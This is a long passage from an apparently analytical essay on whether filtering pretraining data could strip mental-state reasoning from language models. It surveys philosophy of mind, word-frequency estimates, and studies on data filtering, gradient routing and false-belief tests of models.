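Chisholm thought the failure of the translation showed that the vocabulary was indispensable. W. V. Quine agreed in *Word and Object* (1960) that the translation fails, but he concluded that a strict scientific account of the world should do without the vocabulary. He was still happy to use it in daily life.

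Even if no amount of behavioural description adds up to a statement of belief, developers can't assume that deleting such statements removes something the rest of the corpus cannot replace. A model has to predict text, and it may be able to infer beliefs from behaviour without translating one into the other. In the same way, doctors infer a virus from its symptoms even though "has the virus" doesn't mean "has a fever and a cough".

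David Lewis also had an answer to the circularity, which was to define all the mental terms at once. Suppose that facing the tin as the cake goes in causes a certain belief, that missing lunch causes a certain desire, and that the two together cause a person to open the tin. Lewis's method replaces the names of the mental states with variables:

∃x ∃y (facing the tin as the cake goes in causes *x*, missing lunch causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause opening the tin)

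The formula picks out the two states by their causes and effects, without using mental-state terms. A corpus full of such connections might lead a model to form its own equivalents of *x* and *y*. However, Lewis started with the everyday theory and removed its mental-state terms, whereas a model would have to infer the theory from the events.

Sentences about possibility share the logical feature Chisholm noted in sentences about belief. "It is possible that the cake is in the tin" leaves open whether the cake is there, just as "She believes that the cake is in the tin" does. A filter that searched for this feature would delete both kinds of sentence.

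Daniel Dennett was more concerned with prediction, which is also what pretraining rewards. Taking what he called the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his essay *True Believers* (1981), a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle competes with an ordinary person to predict what will happen. They watch a Mrs Gardner take a phone call, which makes it clear that her husband is bringing his boss home and that she wants him to buy some wine. Within seconds, the person predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and the person's success looks like magic to him.

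Dennett argued that human behaviour contains patterns that anyone can capture easily by attributing beliefs and desires, and that a predictor that doesn't attribute them must either miss the patterns or do vastly more work. He also claimed that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, but only the argument about prediction matters to a developer. A language model has limited capacity and a great deal of behaviour to predict, so if Dennett is right, training on millions of stories like the stripped version of Ruth's should favour something that works like belief attribution.

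In 1981 Ned Block objected with the example of a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. The intentional stance would predict this machine as well as it predicts a person, though the machine understands nothing. No real computer could hold such a table, but the example shows that good prediction doesn't strictly require a model of beliefs. A trained network could do some of this prediction without one, using a large collection of shortcuts, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the experiments by Muchovej and colleagues. Dennett was also willing to take the intentional stance towards chess programs and even thermostats. If the stance helps to predict them too, training on text about machines, like training on text about people, could teach a model to take it.

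In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars told a story that comes close to the missing experiment. He imagined a community whose language covers objects, behaviour, and what people say and mean by it, but has no words for thoughts. Its members notice that people often act intelligently while saying nothing. A genius called Jones proposes that something like speech then goes on inside them. This inner episode can mean that the cake is in the tin, just as a spoken sentence can. The theory predicts what silent people do, so Jones teaches it to the others, who eventually learn to report their own thoughts without observing their behaviour. Sellars concluded that people could acquire the concept of a thought as a theory about behaviour rather than by looking inward.

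Jones's people speak roughly the language that would be left if a developer used a word list to remove mental-state terms. Jones rebuilds what is missing by modeling thoughts on speech. If the developer also deleted every report of what people said and meant, Jones would have nothing to model thoughts on.

Chisholm objected, in an exchange of letters published in 1958, that words have meaning only because they express thoughts. On his view, people who can discuss what an utterance means already have the concept that Jones supposedly invents, so a corpus that kept such discussions would still contain mental concepts. Other philosophers, including Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, think that people predict what others will do largely by imagining themselves in the same position, and doubt that they rely on a theory at all. If they are right, Jones was helped by having a mind much like those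 he was explaining, which a language model may lack. Sellars's story shows at most that mental-state words are not needed in advance. It doesn't show how often a learner without them would succeed.

### How many documents a word list would flag

A developer who accepted these limits might still want to delete the surface layer. Suppose that the rule is to remove any document with at least two mental-state terms, so that a single stray "you know" does not condemn a page. If the terms occur independently at a rate of *r* per word, a document of *L* words contains *rL* of them on average. The chance that it has none is e^(−*rL*), and the chance that it has exactly one is *rL*e^(−*rL*). The filter therefore removes it with probability

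1 − (1 + *rL*)e^(−*rL*).

For a 500-word document, this comes to about 96 per cent at 10 terms per 1,000 words and about 26 per cent at 2 per 1,000.

Measured rates span this range and extend beyond it. *Corpus Linguistics and the Study of English Grammar* (Biber, 2005) lists *know*, *think*, *want* and *mean* among the twelve most common lexical verbs in English. *Know*, *think* and *want* together occur 14.4 times per 1,000 words in British conversation but 2.3 times in British newspapers. *The Role of Frequency in ELT* (Leech, 2001) gives a rate of 0.945 per 1,000 for *want* in the British National Corpus, a large mixed collection from the early 1990s. *Know* and *think* are each more common than *want* in that corpus, and the three together occur 4.3 times per 1,000 words.

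Web documents are often longer than 500 words. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web portion of OLMo 2's public training data has 3.32 trillion words in 2.95 billion documents, or an average of about 1,125 words each. Lengths vary widely, and a few very long documents raise the average.

The assumption of independence is wrong, because words cluster. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond Word Frequency*, measured the gaps between successive uses of the same word in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. *Theory* and *also* were equally frequent, but *theory* came in much denser bursts with longer gaps between them. Verbs involving mental representation, such as *believe*, clustered less than nouns of the same frequency, which makes sense, since people have beliefs about every topic. The formula would therefore badly overestimate the spread of a topical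 word like *virus*, but it is less misleading for mental-state terms.

A simple correction lets the expected number of terms vary between documents. If that number follows an exponential distribution, in which most documents have fewer terms than average and a few have many more, the chance of two or more terms becomes (*rL*/(1 + *rL*))². The 96 per cent above then falls to 69 per cent, but the 26 per cent falls only to 25 per cent. The table applies both formulas to the measured rates.

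| Words counted | Rate per 1,000 words | 500 words, independent | 500 words, clustered | 1,125 words, independent | 1,125 words, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *know, think, want* in conversation | 14.4 | 99% | 77% | over 99% | 89% |
| *know, think, want* in the British National Corpus | 4.3 | 64% | 47% | 96% | 69% |
| *know, think, want* in newspapers | 2.3 | 33% | 29% | 74% | 53% |
| *know, think, want, say* in newspapers | 8.2 | 91% | 65% | over 99% | 81% |

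Web text includes forums that resemble conversation and articles that resemble newspapers, so filtering on the three verbs alone would probably flag more than half of a typical web corpus, whereas filters for dangerous biology have removed less than a tenth. A realistic list would have dozens of terms and flag more. The last row adds *say*, which a developer would also have to filter to deprive Jones of speech. *Say* is by far the most common lexical verb in newspapers, and adding it nearly triples the share of 500-word articles flagged, assuming words occur independently.

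A model would learn nothing about anyone's mind from many of these hits. Barak and colleagues note that children use mental verbs in fixed phrases well before they use them to refer to mental content, and adults also say "you know" and "I mean" out of habit. A developer could try to filter out fewer documents by listing only terms with a clearer meaning, but those terms tend to be rare. Leech gives 14 uses per million for the verb *desire*, about one for every 67 of *want*.

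Checking by hand confirms that word lists can both pick out the wrong words and miss the right ones. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, tested a program that sorts words into psychological and other categories, using posts by eight people. In some categories, only about half of the words it picked out belonged there, and in some it found only 42 per cent of the words it should have. The sample was small and the categories were not specifically about beliefs, but a list of mental-state terms would have the same problem with words that have several uses.

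Searching for the grammar of belief reports would not narrow down the text to remove by much. English typically reports a belief with a verb that takes a whole clause as its object, as in "Sarah thought the Earth was flat". *Children's Sentential Complement Use Leads the Theory of Mind Development Period* (Rabkina, Nakos and Forbus, 2019) counts verbs used this way in recorded family conversations. Mothers used 7 per 100 sentences when the child was 12 months old and 16 per 100 at 38 months. At the higher rate, a ten-sentence passage has roughly an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one. The count also includes verbs that don't report beliefs, such as *say*, so a filter based on this construction would delete a lot of reported speech too.

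All of these rates come from older or narrower collections than the ones developers use. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes using a searchable index to count exact phrases in two public training corpora, the Pile (about 383 billion tokens) and Dolma (about 2.6 trillion). The same index could supply better rates for *thinks* or *wants*, though the share of documents flagged would also depend on how those words are distributed across documents.

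An English word list would not carry over well to other languages. The Mandarin verb *yǐwéi* means roughly "to think falsely", whereas English usually leaves it to context to show that a reported belief is mistaken. Deleting documents with *yǐwéi* would remove unusually direct evidence that beliefs can be false, but a translator who rendered the list's *think* with a more neutral Mandarin verb would miss *yǐwéi* altogether. In Turkish, past-tense endings distinguish *geldi*, "he came", from *gelmiş*, "he came, so I gather", so ordinary verbs carry information about how the speaker knows something. No word list could remove that information without removing much of the language.

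### Mathematics, code, tables and manuals

A corpus with no stories or conversations is the obvious counterexample, and developers already collect some of the material for one. Code and mathematics together make up 15.0 per cent of SmolLM3's data, 10.5 per cent of OLMo 3's and 7.4 per cent of Marin's, according to a comparison of several open models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Specialised mathematics is scarcer. According to *OLMo-Detect*, OLMo 2's corpus has 24 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, proofs and related code, compared with 3.71 trillion tokens of general web pages.

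Even mathematical writing presupposes minds. Textbook proofs address a reader whom the author wants to convince, with phrases such as "suppose that" and "we want to show". Word problems are about people who buy, share and owe things. In a well-known type of logic puzzle, prisoners deduce the colours of their own hats from what the others evidently don't know, which takes several levels of mental-state reasoning. Developers also deliberately add dialogue to mathematical training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 898 million tokens of a synthetic set called TinyMATH Mind in a later training stage. The set is named after a technique that rewrites mathematics as dialogue, for example between a teacher and a student. Proofs written for a computer to check presuppose much less about minds, at least once the comments are removed.

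Programmers also use code comments to apologise, warn each other and guess what an earlier colleague was trying to do. Deleting the comments leaves names such as `expected_result` and error messages such as "Did you mean…?" Replacing those with arbitrary symbols still leaves program behaviour designed around what people think and intend. A login page that locks after five wrong passwords makes sense only if somebody might be guessing, and an undo button exists because people do things they didn't intend. A model would predict such code better if it could account for these reasons.

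Tables vary more than the other kinds of text in how much they presuppose minds. Boiling points and star positions don't depend on anyone's beliefs, except in the choice of what to measure. But a railway timetable with extra trains at eight in the morning reflects where people want to be at nine, and a record of auction bids reflects what each bidder thought the others would pay. Instruction manuals presuppose minds more than they appear to. "Hold the button for five seconds to avoid deleting your files by accident" describes a user's likely mistake, and the writers of most warnings had foreseen something foolish that a user might plan to do.

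A strict selection would leave the developer with formal proofs, stripped code and tables of physical measurements. Some language models have been trained on this kind of data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, included a language model that they trained from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. The model suggested extra points and lines to a program that made the deductions, and together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other researchers train similar networks on protein sequences, which are not human writing.

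These systems show that a model can be useful without training on text about minds, but only in a narrow field. AlphaGeometry could not process the original problems until they were translated into a formal language. A model trained on the wider selection could probably complete a proof, translate between programming languages or continue a table of measurements. It could not draft a letter, explain its proof to a beginner or work out what a customer wanted from a piece of software. Fine-tuning it to follow requests in English would bring back mental-state vocabulary and the need to interpret a speaker. The developer could give it a fixed command language instead, but users would then have to specify exactly what they wanted.

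## Filtering mental-state text out of the training data

A developer who wants a model that can still draft letters and answer customers has to remove mental-state content from the training data but keep the ordinary prose around it. Researchers have filtered training data for medicine, viral proteins and dangerous biology, and have measured what the models lost and how easily they regained it. A developer would probably start from these methods, but mental-state text causes problems at almost every step.

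### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a web corpus and trained language models from scratch on the rest, to keep the models from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virus engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves but closely related to the dangerous material.

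They began by building a word list. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to search about 15,000 scientific papers on these subjects for technical terms that rarely occur in general text, and to check whether each term was relevant. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers rather than in papers on general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "phage library", and the filter flagged any document with two or more of them. On labelled test documents, it flagged 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

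A small model, ModernBERT-Large, was fine-tuned to classify the documents that the word list had flagged, so that some of the harmless ones could be kept. Its roughly 198,000 training examples included the hazardous papers, general biology papers and web pages that Llama had labelled. Dangerous knowledge can also appear outside scientific papers, so another model rewrote many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train one of the language models.

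The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra science text and instructions. The strong filter used only the word list throughout, while the weak filter added the classifier in the final stage.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
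| Final-stage documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biology questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the biology questions, so the filtered models had almost no knowledge that helped when they couldn't compare the options. The average score on general tests fell by about half a point with the strong filter and rose with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated ability, even though filtering removed some unrelated text, such as a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19. More than 90 per cent of the corpus remained.

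The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on hazardous papers. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. That much fine-tuning still takes little computing, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the larger obstacle, because WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. An attacker trying to restore mental-state reasoning would not need experts, since any collection of novels has suitable text.

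Filtering also did not stop models from using the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. For mental-state reasoning, the equivalent might be a prompt with an explanation that people act on what they last saw, followed by some worked examples. It is unclear whether a filtered model could apply this explanation to a new situation, because that takes more than finding an answer in a passage.

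### Applying the pipeline to mental-state text

To make a word list, the developer needs a forget collection, which could consist of false-belief stories and dialogue from novels, and another collection to compare it with. Suppose the two collections are in the same proportion as the biology papers (24,453 hazardous to 66,360 general) and all documents are equally long. A word that is equally common in both then has 27 per cent of its occurrences in the forget collection, so the 40 per cent rule excludes it. To get onto the list, a word must be about 1.8 times as common in the forget collection as in the other.

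*Know*, *think* and *want* are about six times as common in conversation as in newspapers. If the developer compares dialogue with news, these verbs go on the filter's word list, and the filter probably flags more than half of the web. But a useful assistant also has to handle tutoring, requests for advice and customer emails. If the developer adds such text to the news side of the comparison, the three verbs may be about equally common on both sides and drop off the list, leaving specialist terms such as *false belief*, *mentalising* and *double bluff*. That list would remove psychology papers about mental-state reasoning but leave nearly all the text in which people use it.

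A classifier could consider the whole passage, but people would have to label its training examples. They could label a passage as mental-state text if predicting what comes next requires knowing what somebody believes, wants or intends. Ruth's story would count even without its mental-state terms, and the railway timetable with extra morning trains arguably would too. Labellers would agree more easily on a narrower test, such as whether anyone acts on a mistaken belief, but this would keep every passage in which people act on true beliefs. A model could learn from those passages that people look for things where they left them.

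Rewriting papers in other formats helped the biology classifier recognise a subject in any genre, but it would backfire here. The instructions for the lecture version require a conversational tone, rhetorical questions and clear explanations of complex concepts. All of these depend on what an audience is likely to understand, so a chemistry paper chosen as an example of text to keep would become an example of text to remove.

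O'Brien and colleagues also set their classifier's threshold very low, at just over 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rejected a document if any part of it scored higher. This was practical because few documents discuss virology. A mental-state classifier with the same threshold might reject almost every document.

The developer would then have to replace the lost text. The filtered biology models needed only slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. If a word list removed 69 per cent of documents, the earlier estimate for long documents with the vocabulary of a mixed corpus, the developer would need more than three passes or a lot of new text. Longer documents are more likely to contain two listed words, so the share of text lost would be higher than the share of documents removed.

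The forget set and the retain set share most of their documents, so even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem. For example, a web page on which a teacher explains photosynthesis to a confused pupil is good training both in biology and in working out what someone has misunderstood. A filter has to either keep the page, including the mental-state reasoning, or delete it and lose the biology.

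### Which abilities filtering suits

Filtering has worked less well against some other harmful behaviour. Two teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models could be easier to trick than models trained on it. They suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models further and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

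To reconcile this with their own results, they distinguish knowledge from propensities. A propensity, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, which they suspect is why filtering can remove it.

Mental-state reasoning is an ability, so it is more like knowledge of virology than a habit of swearing. But like toxicity, it doesn't consist of precise facts, and a model could learn it from documents on almost any subject. Their explanation therefore gives a reason to expect filtering to work badly. That explanation is a conjecture, though, and their experiments didn't include a general skill.

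### Filtering single tokens

When a document contains both useful and unwanted text, a developer can try to remove only the unwanted part. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, while trying to preserve biology. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, which suggests that a few words in an otherwise unrelated document can teach a model something.

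Labelling tokens by hand would take too long, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Finally, they used these labels to train a classifier that needs less compute, and ran it over the whole corpus.

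They filtered the labelled tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token removal raised the loss on medical text so much that a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, it could do so with about 30 times less. The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. One of these models told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the closest subject to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

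They also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the forget set. They fine-tuned each of the largest models on medical articles until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over RMU was much smaller than its advantage over other methods in *Deep Ignorance*.

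Token filtering would let a developer remove mental-state words and keep nearly all of the corpus, including pages on subjects such as photosynthesis. *Know*, *think* and *want*, for example, make up only 1.4 per cent of the words in conversation. But the remaining text would still contain most of the evidence about what people believe.

### What a masked sentence still teaches

Ruth's story begins with this sentence:

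> Ruth knew that her brother wanted the last of the cake, so she hid it in the bread bin.

If a filter replaces the words that refer to mental states or imply them, the model reads:

> Ruth ____ that her brother ____ the last of the cake, so she ____ it in the bread bin.

Blanking out the names of a disease and a drug removes most of the medical information from a sentence about treatment. But blanking out mental-state words leaves the content of a belief in place, because that content usually consists of ordinary words such as "brother" and "cake".

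The model could even learn to treat the placeholder as a mental-state term. Because the placeholder appears wherever such a term used to be, the model could learn that the words after "Ruth ____ that" may be false and yet help to predict what Ruth does. The same blank replaces "knows", "thinks" and "suspects". Losing those distinctions would hurt the model in some cases, but it could still learn from "Maxi ____ that the chocolate is in the cupboard" that Maxi will go to the cupboard.

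Spreading the label to neighbouring words, as Rathi and Radford did, would remove the content too:

> Ruth ____, so she ____ it in the bread bin.

This deletion is more thorough, but it also removes the cake, and the rest of the story still describes her brother searching the oven and the fridge.

Loss masking would do less, because the model would still read *knew* and *wanted* and be trained to predict "bread bin" from them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a model may form useful representations of words it only reads. It might then rarely write *thinks* but still make good use of the word when a user writes it. Loss masking would therefore be a poor safeguard against manipulation, which mainly requires understanding the other person.

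The words that teach a model the most about mental-state reasoning may not be mental-state terms. Suppose the story continues with Ruth coming home, wanting a snack and opening the bread bin. To predict *bread* instead of *fridge*, a model has to keep track of where she thinks the cake is. Training on that word rewards mental-state reasoning even though the word names a kitchen container, so a filter would have to hide it here but keep it in a recipe.

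Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies tokens that contain medical knowledge, as a proxy for tokens that make a model better at medicine. They acknowledge this weakness in general terms, noting that some data build a capability without containing the corresponding knowledge, and call filtering "a blunt instrument". The proxy worked well for medicine, where a model can't easily work out the dose of a drug from text about other things. It is likely to work much less well for mental-state reasoning, which a model can practise on stories about everyday things such as cake.

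They suggest that future filters could estimate how much each piece of data contributes to a capability. If a developer applied this method to false-belief questions, it might correctly identify *bread* as a word to hide. But it might also identify a large part of all narrative text, and then the developer would again have to delete most of what the model needs.

The filtered model might also fail to recognise which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They think this was because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. A question about what Ruth *thinks* might stand out in the same way. But "Where will Ruth look for the cake?"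 contains only familiar words, so a model would have no such signal that the question is about a mind.

### Filtering with nearly perfect labels

In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues worked with data that are much easier to label. They trained protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in a protein much as other language models predict words. Biological databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins without guessing. Their broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

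In one of their tests, a model ranks mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and its score is the ranking's correlation with laboratory results. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in those trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the increases were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering thus removed much of what the larger models would have learned about viral proteins, with little effect on what they learned about other proteins.

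This worked partly because the models didn't generalise much between groups of viruses. When the researchers removed only some viral families from a mid-sized model's training data, its predictions for the other families barely got worse. Mental-state reasoning probably transfers more easily. A model that learned from fairy tales that people act on false beliefs could apply this to office emails, so a filter that missed the fairy tales could leave much of the ability intact.

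Even with such good labels, fine-tuning on the removed viral families restored the lost performance for less than $80, although the cost grew with the size of the model. Fine-tuning on data the filter permitted also helped. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model, though the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

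### Confining the ability to removable parameters

Labels for mental-state text would be far less accurate than labels for viral proteins, and filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model worse at everything else.

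In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) propose a method that does not require removing text from the corpus and may work even when some labels are missing. Ordinary training updates the whole network after each prediction error. Gradient routing restricts the updates from forget data so that they mainly change a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

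Routing's advantage over filtering comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If a filter misses a document about viruses, the whole model learns from it. With routing, the reserved parameters have already learned about viruses from the labelled documents, so they help to predict the missed one. This reduces the prediction errors, which gives the rest of the network a weaker training signal to learn about viruses.

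In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word *California* to a single position in a model's internal activity. Related words that they had not routed, such as *Oregon* and *Sacramento*, also became associated with that position. In another experiment, they routed 20 words about viruses and cells. After they deleted the reserved parameters and briefly retrained the model, its loss was 0.18 higher on papers about dangerous biology and 0.03 higher on general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation.

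These results suggest that a developer could route *think*, *know* and *want* to reserved parameters, which might then absorb the reasoning in stories that contain none of these verbs. Absorption may not extend that far, however, because *think* is less closely related to the *bread* in Ruth's bread bin than *California* is to *Sacramento*, which often occurs in similar contexts.

Cloud and colleagues also compared routing with filtering. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed. This is discouraging for removing mental-state reasoning, because most documents involve it.

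In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage with a variant that blocks corrections more precisely. They tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about 1 million. They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Routing removed more biology than deleting every article on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it kept more knowledge of the other three subjects. The model was slightly worse on general text, as if it had trained with about 5 per cent less compute. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for the strictest filter, compared with 13 million for RMU.

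These models were small, with at most 254 million weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design in models with up to 5 billion. They gave subjects such as virology and cybersecurity their own modules, which a developer can switch on or off for each user. They also trained an 800-million-weight model with only half of the data labelled. They then measured what share of a normal model's training compute would produce the same performance on the removed subjects. The share was 85 per cent with filtering, so the model had lost little, and 60 per cent with modules. A developer could in principle use such a module to give a tutoring assistant mental-state reasoning and withhold it from a sales assistant.

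Overlapping capabilities add to the difficulty caused by missing labels. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Cloud and colleagues say that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off more efficient.

Absorption could make the overlap worse. Parameters that specialise in mental states would help to predict nearly every conversation, so they might also absorb skills such as keeping track of a topic or answering politely, and deleting them would remove those skills too. Shilov and colleagues guard against such dependence by switching the reserved parameters off while the model trains on some of the retain set. But including conversation in that text would push the rest of the network to learn mental-state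 reasoning, while using only code and tables would give it no practice at conversing without the reserved parameters.

A small trial could show how serious this is. Cloud and colleagues' story models had only 28 million weights, and children's stories often have characters who hide things and look in the wrong place. A researcher could route the mental-state terms and delete the reserved parameters. They could then compare the loss on words that depend on a character's belief with the loss on words that depend only on where an object really is. However, a model this small might never learn to track beliefs, so the researcher would have to check that it does before removing anything.

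## Whether a model would learn mental-state reasoning from the text that remains

Any practical filter would leave many stories in which people act on their beliefs. Filtering can therefore work only if a model learns mental-state reasoning mostly from words for mental states, rather than from descriptions of what people do. The closest evidence on this comes from models trained on unfiltered text.

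### How the ability appears during training

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Sean Trott and colleagues gave 41 models 192 short passages based on the false-belief task. In one, David and Marta come home with some wine, and David puts it in the garage. He goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David returns, and the passage ends with "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to *garage* and *fridge*. In half of the passages David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. The passages also vary the order in which they mention the two places, so that a model can't succeed by repeating the last one.

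Fourteen of the 41 models were significantly more likely to name the original place when the character had missed the move. The best models answered 74.5 per cent of the passages correctly, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. The average across models was 56.4 per cent, and guessing would score 50. A model with ten times as many weights scored about 8 points higher on average. These were small models, with at most a few tens of billions of weights, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. But outsiders can study how the ability arises in a model only if its developers release the training data or saved copies from different stages of training.

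*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, by Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Trott, uses such copies to follow performance on the same passages through pretraining. The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights improved, and only late in pretraining. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, by Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), reports that OLMo 2 did well on a standard grammar test after less than 1 per cent of its training text, but needed 12.5 per cent to beat chance on false beliefs.

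This is mildly encouraging for filtering. If a model needs a great deal of suitable text to learn the ability, a filter that removed most of that text might prevent it from learning. But a larger model might still learn the ability from the remaining text, so a developer who found that filtering worked on a model with 7 billion weights would have to test it again on one with 70 billion.

Rivière and colleagues also gave the 13-billion-weight model unfinished sentences about plain facts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The model generally improved at these earlier than at the false-belief task and did better on them. This makes sense if tracking beliefs builds on tracking objects. A model can practice tracking objects on recipes, repair guides and accident reports, which a mental-state filter would be unlikely to remove. A filtered model could then still learn most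 of what it needs to track beliefs.

The ability was still patchy. The same model could name the character who had moved the shovel but not the one who had put it away. When one character had a false belief about the shovel, the model tended to attribute that belief to the character who had moved the shovel and so knew where it was.

Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions improved its answers about false beliefs, mostly in passages that end with an action, such as David going to get the wine. A developer who tested a filtered model only at the end of pretraining could therefore underestimate how well the finished assistant reasons about false beliefs.

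### What the word "thinks" contributes

Half of the passages end with a belief instead of an action, as in "David thinks the wine is in the". *Thinks* is a non-factive verb, so what follows it may be false, whereas "David knows the wine is in the fridge" implies that it is there. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested four OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, using both endings. The table gives the share of correct answers.

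| Weights | Character missed the move, action ending | Character missed the move, "thinks" | Character saw the move, action ending | Character saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

Much of the 13-billion-parameter model's high score on false-belief questions worded with *thinks* comes from treating whatever somebody "thinks" as wrong. When the character watched the object being moved, and so has a true belief about where it is, the model still gives the wrong place four times out of five.

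A better measure is how much more often a model names the original place when the character missed the move than when she saw it. For the 13-billion model, this gap is 44 percentage points with the action ending and 13 with *thinks*. For the 32-billion model, it is 58 and 33. People's score of 82.7 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 65. The two larger models therefore distinguished better between an informed and an uninformed character without *thinks*. The 7-billion model did worse without it, because it then almost always named the object's real location. These gaps are rough, since each percentage in the table comes from only 48 passages. Rivière and colleagues also reported that even the 13-billion model scored below chance on false beliefs without *thinks*.

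The bias probably comes from how people use the verb. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually either doesn't know whether Bo went or knows that he didn't. A speaker who knew that Bo went would more naturally say "Alex knows". A model can learn from this usage that a false statement often follows *thinks*. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, about as strong as in the typical model. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. Trott and colleagues suggest that a learner can pick up the convention about *thinks* from word statistics, but that taking into account what a character has seen may require keeping a representation of the whole scene.

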